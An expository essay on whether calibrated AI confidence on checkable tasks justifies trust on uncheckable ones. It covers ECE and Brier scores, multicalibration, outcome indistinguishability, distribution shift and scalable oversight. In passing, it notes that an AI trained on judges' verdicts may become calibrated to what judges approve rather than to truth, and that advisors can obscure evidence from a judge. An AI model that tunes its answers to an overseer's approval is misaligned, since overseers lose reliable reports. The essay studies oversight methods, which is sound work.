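# Whether calibration on checkable tasks justifies trust on tasks that cannot be checked

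## Calibrated confidence and tasks that cannot be checked

An AI system can state how confident it is in an answer, usually as a percentage. Its confidence is calibrated if, among answers given with confidence v, a fraction v are correct. We can test this on questions whose answers we know. Suppose an AI gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand test answers, and 900 of them are correct. The same AI then gives 90% confidence to an answer that nobody can verify, such as the claim that a very long safety analysis of a chemical plant has overlooked nothing. It is not obvious whether the test results are a reason to believe this 90% too.

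People often trust each other on this basis. Most of us will believe a weather forecaster about tomorrow if it rained on seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. But tomorrow is the same kind of day as those in her record, and by evening everyone will know whether it rained. When nobody can verify an AI's answer, we never learn whether it was right, and the AI's record may not carry over, because whatever makes the question hard to check may also make the AI worse at answering it.

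The overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept an AI's answer. Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. A label is a recorded answer used to train or score a model, and it can be wrong. A task is checkable if the overseer can obtain correct labels with an acceptable amount of time and money. An uncheckable task also has a correct answer, but the overseer cannot reliably establish it.

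### Measuring calibration

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, give a definition that carries over directly to stated confidence. Let x be a question, p(x) the confidence that the AI states, and y a number that equals 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The confidence is perfectly calibrated when

E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every value v that the AI ever states. Real systems miss this mark, and researchers mostly use two measures of how badly. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, take the gap in each band between the average confidence and the fraction correct, and average the gaps, with each band counting in proportion to its size:

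ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average confidence in band b − fraction correct in band b|

The Brier score averages the squared error of each statement, (p − y)², without grouping statements into confidence bands. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

A recent experiment shows both. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove, state a probability for each, and then try to settle it. They dropped 13 that someone had already settled or that were badly posed. The model solved 9 of the other 87. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

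| Stated confidence | Conjectures | Average confidence | Fraction solved | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The ECE, calculated from the unrounded shares, is 0.513, which is very large. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. The model's average confidence was 62%, but its success rate was 10%. Some of this gap probably comes from the design, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will also pick the ones it overrates, but that still leaves much of the gap unexplained.

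Both measures can be criticized. The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands, and without bands, a tiny change in the forecasts can change it sharply. A forecaster who says 50% every day in a place where it rains on half the days has an ECE of zero. If she instead said 50.001% on the wet days and 49.999% on the dry ones, her ECE without bands would be almost 0.5, although nobody using the forecasts to make plans would notice the difference.

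A deeper limitation is that calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who always states the base rate (the overall frequency of the outcome) is perfectly calibrated. If someone had supplied the base rate for the 87 conjectures in advance, this forecaster would have said 10.3% each time, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.093, but would not have helped a mathematician choose which conjecture to try. The badly calibrated model did help with that choice. Khaitan and colleagues found that it gave a randomly chosen solved conjecture a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

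The Brier score rewards some of both. Its expected value is the squared distance between the stated probability and the best probability anyone could give from the question alone, plus an unavoidable remainder due to chance. We observe only the outcomes, not the best probability, so we cannot tell from a poor score whether the forecaster was bad or the questions were unpredictable.

A forecaster that always gives the base rate can be calibrated, but its number describes the test as a whole and has nothing to do with any particular question in it. Two calibrated forecasters can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Similarly, an AI whose 90% confidence is calibrated can be nearly always right on some kinds of question and right much less often on others. Multicalibration tries to address this by requiring calibration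 within each of many overlapping groups of questions as well as overall.

Some measurements support this worry. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models that are now somewhat dated. The best two had a Brier score of 0.103, against 0.1875 for guessing with 25% confidence each time, and five did worse than guessing. One category contained questions the models had no means of answering, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. On these, the better models gave 25% confidence but were right more often than that. An average over all questions can therefore hide errors in opposite directions.

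### Why a task may be uncheckable

The AI cannot answer the kiosk question, but its response can still be checked because the person who wrote the question had the answer. Whether the AI can answer a question is therefore separate from whether the overseer can check the response. Checking can fail in several ways, and it matters which one applies.

Some answers cannot be checked in time. A forecast about the next thirty years will eventually be proved right or wrong, but the overseer has to act this week. Other answers take too much work to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer found a serious gap, which took about a year to repair. Cases like this are in one respect the mildest, because an overseer who cannot check every answer may still be able to check a random few.

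The problem is worse where human judgement is systematically wrong. The overseer's labels then tend to err in the same direction, so collecting more of them makes the error look better established. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge questions a single advisor who may be arguing for a false answer. When the advisors were human, many of the judges' mistakes occurred because the advisor obscured the relevant evidence. A model that learns from such verdicts can become well calibrated about what judges will approve rather than about what is true.

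Finally, some claims never resolve. Whether a patient who died would have lived on another drug arguably has an answer, but no later event will reveal it. These claims differ from questions with no determinate answer, where confidence cannot be right or wrong. Khaitan and colleagues removed three entries of that second kind because none stated anything clearly true or false.

The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks also moves, and in mathematics it moved a long way in 2026. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, when mathematicians had expected it to take years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib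 communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Human understanding of the proof lags well behind its verification. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reran the checks on all 175,187 files without an error. In his 265-page draft guide for human readers, the central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. An overseer can now know that this theorem is true without being able to understand why.

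Even here, a person must judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such announcements, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is trivially false, because it does not exclude zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. But of the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Two of the answers that Khaitan and colleagues threw out were correct solutions to conjectures that were missing a condition because of transcription errors.

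New tools make uncheckable tasks checkable, starting with those where someone can write down exactly what counts as correct. The remaining tasks are unlikely to be a fair sample of all tasks, so it is hard to infer anything about them from a test record.

### Source data and target data

In the standard statistical setup, the source data are labelled questions on which someone has tested the AI's confidence, and the target data are unlabelled questions on which the overseer wants to use that confidence. Every question in both sets has a correct answer. The aim is to learn how often the AI is right on the target data, using only the labelled source data and the unlabelled target questions.

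A calibrated AI can become overconfident when the mix of questions changes. Suppose 80% of the source questions are routine and 20% are hard, and the AI states 90% confidence on all of them. It gets 95% of the routine questions right and 70% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so it is perfectly calibrated on the source questions. In the target data, the proportions are reversed, and the AI still states 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time.

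This is covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays fixed. The density ratio is how many times more common an input is in the target data than in the source data, here 4 for hard questions and 1/4 for routine ones. An overseer who knows the ratios can weight each source question by its ratio and recover the 75% without any target labels. Covariate shift does not always break calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that calibration survives it exactly when the answers at each confidence level have the same average chance of being correct in both sets. The AI that said 90% to everything was in effect reporting its average accuracy on the test, whereas one that said 95% on routine questions and 70% on hard ones would stay calibrated on any mixture of the two.

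The reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of target input has some chance of appearing in the source data. If the target data include a kind of question that never occurs in the source, reweighting cannot account for it, because there are no examples to weight.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. Suppose the AI gets only 40% of the hard target questions right instead of 70%. Its overall accuracy falls to 51%, but the reweighted estimate is still 75% because it uses the 70% from the source labels. We can use the unlabelled questions to detect the change of mix, but not the concept shift. Where overlap fails, we cannot even say how large the concept shift is. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition then breaks down, because the source data do not determine the relation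 wherever they contain no inputs.

The chance that an answer is correct, given a description of the question, can change when an overseer moves from checkable to uncheckable questions, even though the facts are the same. Suppose the description is just "hard". If the hard questions that people managed to label were the easier ones among them, hard questions in the target data will have a lower chance of success, which is concept shift relative to that description. A finer description can remove this problem but also eliminate the overlap between source and target, since hardly any target question has a counterpart in the source when each question is described by its full text. An overseer who wants to carry confidence across therefore has to choose how to describe questions, and needs some reason to think that the description captures what makes them hard.

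### Scalable oversight

This question matters most to scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant". Its methods aim to let people supervise AI on work that they cannot judge well unaided. These methods are still mostly research, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier laboratory has documented using such a protocol in production. In practice the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If the model's confidence were trustworthy on tasks that this person cannot judge well, they could use it to decide which answers to accept, which to set aside and which to check more thoroughly. If it fails on those tasks,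 a good test record can do harm. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) warns that people may trust a well-calibrated model more readily, so its remaining errors on unfamiliar questions could do more damage than the same errors from a visibly overconfident model.

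## What multicalibration guarantees on the data used to check it

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, 500 about coding and 500 about law, and gives 80% confidence every time. It gets 800 right, so its confidence is calibrated overall. But it gets 450 of the coding questions right and only 350 of the legal ones. Its stated confidence is 10 percentage points too low for coding and 10 points too high for law, and the two errors cancel in the total.

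We can correct this by changing the confidence to 0.9 for coding and 0.7 for law, which lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. This small improvement changes what an overseer would do if she accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.75. Before the correction, she accepts all 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong. Afterward, she accepts only the coding answers, 50 of which are wrong, and can have someone check the legal ones.

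Calibrating each group separately is easy with two groups that don't overlap. It is harder when groups overlap, as legal questions and long questions do, or when there are too many groups to list. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score that should be right for every group of patients that a small decision tree could pick out. Nobody could recalibrate the score separately for each of those groups. Multicalibration sets a standard for such cases, and an existing algorithm meets it.

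### The definition

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. The motivating example is a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That estimate can be right on average and still harm the members who would have repaid.

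Let p(x) be the confidence stated on question x, and p\*(x) the true chance that the answer is correct, given everything in x. For a group S of questions, the slice S_v is the part of S that receives confidence v. The confidence is α-calibrated on S if, once we set aside at most a fraction α of S, every slice of the remainder satisfies

| average of p\*(x) over S_v − v | ≤ α.

A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection C of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. Each group must contain at least a fraction γ of all the questions.

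Nobody observes p\*(x), but in a large slice the fraction of correct answers will be close to the average of p\*(x). For 500 legal answers with a true average of 0.7, the standard deviation of that fraction is about 0.02, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.1. The AI that assigns 0.8 to every answer therefore fails at a tolerance of α = 0.05, but it would just pass at α = 0.1.

The definition measures each gap relative to its own slice. If it measured gaps as a share of all questions, a predictor could spread its statements over thousands of confidence values, each so rare that no error would count. We may set aside the fraction α because some slices are too small to estimate.

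The collection C can be very large, but every group in it must be efficiently identifiable, meaning that a small circuit (a fixed arrangement of elementary logic gates) can compute from a question whether it belongs to the group. Legal questions of more than 500 words that cite a statute are one such group. Typically, C consists of groups defined by small decision trees or by combinations of four attributes.

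Without some such restriction, the standard would be impossible to meet. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days. It rains on eight of them, and the mayor complains about the forecasts for the two sunny days. Those two days are a group on which the forecasts were badly wrong, but nobody could have picked them out in advance. The same is usually true of the set of all questions that an AI gets wrong. The definition requires calibration only on groups that someone with limited computing power could have identified from the input.

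### The algorithm and why it stops

The algorithm starts from any set of confidences. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with 0.5 for everything, but an AI's own stated confidences will do.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands of width λ, and split every group into slices by band.
2. Audit the slices: in each one that is large enough, compare the average confidence with the fraction of correct answers.
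3. If a slice is off by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every confidence in it, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until every slice passes.

An auditor can correct the worst slice first, or correct failing slices in the order they turn up, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do.

It isn't obvious that this ever ends, because correcting one group can miscalibrate another. Suppose the collection contains coding questions, legal questions and long questions, and half of each subject's questions are long. The AI gets 200 of the 250 long coding questions right and all 250 of the short ones. In law, it gets 200 of the 250 long questions right and 150 of the 250 short ones. The totals are the same as before.

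| Stage | Long coding | Short coding | Long legal | Short legal | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| After correcting coding and law | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.150 |
| After correcting long questions | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.145 |
| After correcting coding and law again | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.140 |

The long questions pass at the start, since 400 of the 500 are right. The first corrections move half of them up to 0.9 and half down to 0.7, and both halves then fail. Correcting those halves leaves the short coding questions as the only ones at 0.9, where they fail too. But the Brier score falls at every stage, so the process has to end.

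To prove it, take a slice that makes up a fraction m of all questions. Let d be the fraction correct in the slice minus the average confidence, with |d| ≥ α, and let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correction changes the squared error on each answer in the slice from (y − p)² to (y − p − d)², a decrease of

(y − p)² − (y − p − d)² = 2d(y − p) − d².

The average of y − p over the slice is d, so the average decrease there is 2d² − d² = d². Over all the questions, squared error falls by md², which is at least mα². Cutting off predictions below 0 or above 1 cannot increase the error, because y lies between 0 and 1. Since the squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, there can be at most 1/(mα²) corrections if every corrected slice has mass at least m.

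In the two-group example, m is 0.5 and d is 0.1 for each correction, so each lowers the Brier score by 0.005. The general bound on the number of corrections is much looser. The algorithm ignores slices that make up less than a fraction αλ of their group, so the smallest slice it corrects has mass αλγ. With λ equal to α, the bound becomes 1/(α⁴γ). For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, multiplying this by a starting score of 0.16 gives a limit of 51,200 corrections, though two are enough. With real data, the auditor has only estimates of the fraction correct. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require these estimates to be accurate to within α/4 and show that each correction still lowers the score by at least mα²/16.

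The same argument shows why multicalibration does not sacrifice accuracy for fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any set of existing predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared error, measured against the true chances, is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set. This guarantee is weak unless α is very small. At α = 0.01 the bound is 0.06, more than a third of the Brier score in the example. The step-by-step decrease is more useful for someone correcting an existing AI's confidence.

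### What it costs

The finished predictor is a list of corrections. To compute the confidence for a new question, we go through the list and add each correction's stored amount if the question belongs to that correction's group and its current confidence lies in that correction's band. If each group has a circuit of size s that decides membership, each correction adds roughly s to the predictor's size. There are O(1/α⁴γ) corrections, where O hides a constant factor, so the whole predictor has size O(s/α⁴γ).

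This bound does not depend on the number of groups or on the complexity of the true chances p\*(x). A fairly small predictor can therefore be multicalibrated on an enormous collection of groups even when those chances are too complicated for anyone to compute. That makes multicalibration attainable, but it also means that passing the audit is no evidence that the predictor has captured what determines which answers are right.

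The algorithm also needs labels, and there is a trap in reusing them. Each correction changes the confidences and therefore the slices, so the auditor chooses later questions to ask of the data in the light of earlier answers. In this way she can end up fitting accidents of the sample. Drawing fresh labels for every correction avoids the problem but is expensive: a simple analysis gives a number of labels that grows as 1/(α⁶γ⁶). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead add noise to the audit results, using a technique from differential privacy that limits how much any one label can affect what the algorithm learns. Their guarantee then extends to unseen questions from the same source, at a cost of

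O( log|C| / (α^5.5 γ^1.5) )

labels. The number of groups enters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand groups to a million merely doubles the bill. Rare groups are costlier. Halving γ multiplies the cost by about 2.8, though under the simple analysis it would have been 64.

Later work mostly uses a slightly different error, ε, which is the ECE of the worst group, with each slice weighted by its share of all questions rather than of the group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that reaching error ε takes about 1/ε³ labels, which are necessary and sufficient once the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks. Overall calibration takes only about 1/ε², because predicting the base rate every time is enough. The original algorithm, converted to this measure, needs about 1/ε⁷. For ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 8,000 labels for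 multicalibration, 400 for overall calibration and 1.28 billion for the original algorithm.

The lower bound comes from a problem with roughly 1/ε different inputs, whose chances of success rise in steps. There are few groups, but a predictor can't be calibrated on all of them without getting almost every step right, and each step takes about 1/ε² labels to estimate. If the number of groups is fixed at k, the total number of labels needed falls to about 1/ε², because k groups divide the questions into at most 2^k cells and the success rate can be estimated in each. This is practical for three groups, but twenty groups can produce about a million cells.

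Until recently, the methods that reached 1/ε³ gave randomised confidences, so the same question could receive 60% once and 70% the next time. This makes the predictor harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) reaches the same rate with a fixed confidence for each question. It also shows how much randomness can improve a predictor's apparent calibration. In its example, two questions are equally common, and the AI always gets the first wrong and the second right. On the first question, the predictor states a confidence of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. On the second, it states 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if we fix its choice for each question, its calibration error is at least 1/6.

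### Why the audit can be hard

The slowest part of the algorithm is the search for a failing slice. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, which is too slow for a collection as large as all small decision trees. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a faster search amounts to solving weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in machine learning. A weak agnostic learner receives labelled examples. If some rule in a class has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, the learner must return a rule with a smaller but still useful correlation τ. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the labels well.

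To audit with a weak learner, the auditor takes all the questions in one confidence band and labels each with its error, the confidence minus the outcome. If a group is miscalibrated in that band, membership of the group correlates with these errors, so the learner will find a rule that correlates with them too. That rule may not be a group in the collection, but shifting the confidences along it still lowers the squared error. Conversely, a multicalibrated predictor for the class yields a weak learner that predicts "yes" when the predictor's confidence in "yes" is higher than in "no", and "no" otherwise. Multicalibration and weak learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

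If C contains every group that a circuit of moderate size can pick out, weak agnostic learning is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. An overseer therefore has to choose a simpler collection or run an ordinary learning program that may miss failing groups. If such a program finds no failing group, that is some evidence in the AI's favour, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

Checking a predictor that someone else has trained can be even harder. The error ε measures how bad a single group is across all confidence levels together, and the gaps at different levels may have different signs. With m levels, there are 2^m combinations of signs. Okoroafor proves that for some classes even approximating ε well is NP-hard (so almost certainly infeasible in general), although learning a new multicalibrated predictor for the same class is feasible. Swap multicalibration uses a stricter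 error that is easier to estimate, because the auditor can pick a different group at each confidence level and so does not have to search over combinations. An overseer can use a small swap error to certify that the ordinary error is also small.

### Outcome indistinguishability

We can also think of an audit as an attempt to tell the real world from a simulated one. In the real data, each question comes with a record of whether the AI's answer was correct. In the simulated data, the questions are the same, but a biased coin decides each record, with p(x) as the chance of "correct". Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, say that a predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test A in the class,

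| Pr[A accepts a real record] − Pr[A accepts a simulated record] | ≤ ε.

In the coding and legal example, a test that accepts only legal questions answered correctly with confidence 0.8 accepts 35% of the real records (350 of 1,000) and 40% of the records with simulated outcomes. The difference of 0.05 is the legal slice's share of the data, 0.5, times its error of 0.1. After the confidence is corrected to 0.7, the corresponding test accepts 35% in both cases.

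How hard the tests are to pass depends on what they can inspect. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival, with four levels of access. At the first level, the board receives patients and outcomes but not the predictions. At the second, it also receives the prediction for each patient in the sample. At the third, it can query the program about any patient, including invented ones, and at the fourth, it can read the code. The second level is equivalent to multicalibration, in that each can enforce the other with groups and tests of similar complexity. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) also considers tests that receive the prediction but not the input. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor that passes every such test exactly is perfectly calibrated overall.

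At the second level, a predictor of size O(s/ε²) can pass all tests of size s. When tests can make q queries to the predictor, the one that Dwork and colleagues construct has size s·q^O(1/ε²), and the size grows far faster when tests have access to its code. A much better construction is unlikely, because a small test can use queries to check answers it could not compute itself. For example, counting the groups of ten people in a large social network who all know each other is very slow, but it becomes easy given correct counts of groups of nine in smaller networks. A test can query the predictor for those smaller counts and use them to check the larger one. A chain of such tests forces the predictor to solve the hardest problem almost correctly, so it can't be much simpler than the truth.

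Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a risk-prediction program, since a file of its past predictions supports only weaker tests. An overseer of an AI has the same reason to want query access. However, the hardness proof relies on problems whose hard cases break down into easier ones, and many questions people want to ask an AI cannot be broken down this way.

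The framework also shows why multicalibration takes more labels than a fixed list of tests. Noarov and Roth need about log|A|/ε² labels for a list of |A| tests. Catching every pattern of errors in multicalibration requires a test for each pairing of a group with a combination of signs over about 1/ε confidence levels. The logarithm of the number of tests is then about 1/ε plus the logarithm of the number of groups, and dividing by ε² gives the 1/ε³ term.

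Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, extend the method beyond right-or-wrong outcomes to ones such as the next word in a text, and to data that arrive in any order without a fixed source. After T rounds, the average difference that any test in their class can detect is at most of order 1/√T. But the true outcome has to be revealed after every round, and a model can pass the chosen tests without coming close to the truth.

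### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement. It requires the average confidence in each group to match the fraction correct, even if individual confidence levels are miscalibrated. It corresponds to the lowest level of access, where tests never receive the predictions. It is much easier to meet, but an AI can pass while being overconfident on half of the legal answers and equally underconfident on the other half. An intermediate standard, calibrated multiaccuracy, also requires calibration over all questions together, which often but not always exposes such errors. In the following example, each cell contains 250 answers.

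| Stated confidence | Coding, fraction right | Law, fraction right | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The AI's average confidence matches its accuracy in each subject, and each confidence level matches its accuracy over both subjects combined, so the AI meets the intermediate standard exactly. Yet its confidence is off by 0.1 in every cell, which multicalibration would detect. On legal questions its confidence carries no information, since answers at 0.8 are right no more often than answers at 0.6.

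Adding overall calibration makes multiaccuracy far more useful. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) round each prediction at 0.5 to get a yes-or-no guess, then compare how often the guesses are right. If the best rule in the collection is right 90% of the time, multiaccuracy alone guarantees only that the rounded predictor is right 80% of the time. If the best rule is right 75% of the time, the guarantee drops to 50%, which is no better than random guessing, and in some cases no other way of using the predictions does better. With overall calibration added, the rounded predictor is right at least as often as the best rule.

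The combination is also fairly easy to obtain, because ordinary regression tends to produce multiaccurate predictions and standard software can then calibrate them. How much data this takes depends on the measure of calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* cites an earlier lower bound of about 1/ε^2.5 labels for non-random predictors when the measure is ECE. That is between the number of labels needed for calibration alone and the number needed for multicalibration.

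An overseer might care less about a predictor's numbers than about the decisions she bases on them. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that supports decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in some benchmark class, for every loss function (a measure of how bad each mistake is) in a broad family. Multicalibration implies this property, but an omnipredictor can be far from calibrated. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, construct omnipredictors whose average prediction is off by at least 0.25 from the overall frequency of the outcome. A good record of decisions is therefore weak evidence that the confidences behind them are calibrated. The same paper shows that if an omnipredictor must also correctly forecast how its decisions will compare with those of each benchmark rule, the combined requirement is equivalent, under mild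 conditions, to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

### Limits without any change in the data

All these guarantees depend on which groups the collection includes. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of contract questions and 50% of tax questions, and the legal half of the test contains equal numbers of each. If the collection includes law but neither of these topics, a confidence of 0.7 on every legal answer passes. A collection can also include two groups without including their overlap. An AI could be right on 80% of coding questions, legal questions, long questions and short questions, but on 90% of long coding and short legal questions and 70% of short coding and long legal questions. A uniform confidence of 0.8 is then calibrated on all four groups but off by 0.1 on every combination of subject and length.

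Multicalibration also protects small groups less. With γ at 5%, a type of question that makes up 4% of the data has no protection of its own, and even within a protected group the definition exempts up to a fraction α of the members. The later measure has no minimum size, but a group with 1% of the questions can never contribute an error above 0.01, so at ε = 0.01 its confidences could be entirely wrong. This is a serious gap for an overseer who is mainly concerned about a rare kind of dangerous mistake. She can add that kind to the collection as its own group and gather extra labels for it, but only if she has thought of it and can recognise it from the input.

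Groups can also depend only on information in the description of the question. Dwork and colleagues point out that a richer description may expose errors that no earlier test could have found. The algorithm can then continue from the current predictor rather than start over, and the steady fall in squared error limits how often a new description can force large changes. But a richer description does not help where the labels are systematically wrong.

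Finally, multicalibration guarantees only averages, even when the collection is very rich. The 500 legal answers might consist of 350 that were certain to be right and 150 that were certain to be wrong. If no test in the class can separate them, a confidence of 0.7 on each answer passes every test, even though each answer's true chance of being right is either 1 or 0. Someone with only those tests has no basis for a better number.

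## When the guarantee carries over to a different mix of inputs

A multicalibration audit covers questions from the source that supplied its labels, but the overseer usually wants to use the AI on a different mix, perhaps with more hard questions or more about law. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest theoretical reason to expect the guarantee to still hold. It uses the fact that selecting a group of questions is nearly the same as changing the mix. If an AI's confidence is right on average for legal questions, it is right on average for a target that contains only legal questions. If it is also right on average for coding questions, it is right on average for any mixture of the two. Testing confidence on a very large number of groups therefore also tests it on a very large number of possible targets, without data from any of them.

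### The derivation

Let w(x) be the density ratio of question x. To average something over the target, we can average it over the source and give each question the weight w(x). With p(x) for the stated confidence and y for the outcome, as before, the average error on the target is

E_target[y − p(x)] = E_source[w(x)(y − p(x))].

Like the reweighting described earlier, this holds only with overlap and under covariate shift.

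The earlier AI states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 95% of routine questions and 70% of hard ones right. Its confidence is therefore 0.05 too low on routine questions and 0.20 too high on hard ones. In the source, where 80% of the questions are routine, the two errors cancel. In the target, where 80% are hard, the weights are 1/4 for routine questions and 4 for hard ones, and the error is 0.8 × 1/4 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 4 × 0.20 = −0.15, which is the difference between the 75% of questions the AI gets right and its stated 90%.

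Now suppose the overseer has tested the confidence on the source with a whole class of functions c(x), and found for each of them that

| E_source[c(x)(y − p(x))] | ≤ α.

A group is the special case where c is 1 for members and 0 for everything else. Other functions can count some questions more heavily than others. If w is in the class, the target error is at most α. If w is not in the class but some c comes close to it, we can split w into c and w − c. Since y − p(x) is never larger than 1 in size,

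| E_target[y − p(x)] | ≤ α + E_source| w(x) − c(x) |.

So the average error on the target is small whenever the density ratio w lies in or near the class of functions tested. The overseer can run the tests without knowing w. Kim and colleagues call the tested condition multicalibration, but it is the weaker condition we have called multiaccuracy, since it is not checked separately at each confidence level. *HappyMap* (2023) confirms that multiaccuracy is enough for this result.

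Kim and colleagues compare a predictor's error with that of propensity score reweighting, the standard way to correct for a change of mix. In reweighting, a statistician takes unlabelled records from the source and the target, estimates how likely each record is to come from one rather than the other, and uses these estimates to weight the labelled source records. She has to repeat this for every new target, which is a lot of work if, for example, many hospitals want to apply one hospital's results. A predictor is universally adaptable for a class of propensity scores if, on every target, its error is at most β more than that of reweighting with the best score in the class. In their theorem, β is α plus the average gap between the true weights and the weights from that score.

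An overseer can check part of this without any target labels. She can train a program to tell source questions from target questions, use it to estimate w, and see whether that estimate is close to the functions she tested. She cannot detect a concept shift from unlabelled questions. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) cautions that earlier results of this kind rely on extra assumptions or have different aims, and do not directly cover the general case of labelled training data and unlabelled test data.

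### Two survey experiments

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two American health surveys, with NHANES (20,050 adults) as the source and NHIS (19,738 adults) as the target. They used ten facts about each person, such as age, income, smoking and general health, to estimate what share of people died within 15 years. They could check the estimates against death certificates for both surveys. The two samples differ a good deal. People aged 75 or over make up 14% of NHANES but 7% of NHIS, and mortality was 27.7% in NHANES and 17.6% in NHIS.

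They used only NHANES to train a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) and then to correct it for multicalibration. The table shows some of their results. Each error is the estimate minus the true rate, in percentage points.

| Group in the target | True rate | Source average | Reweighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
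| Women | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 70–74 | 60.03 | 4.21 | −1.36 | −3.02 | 0.61 |
| Age 75 and over | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

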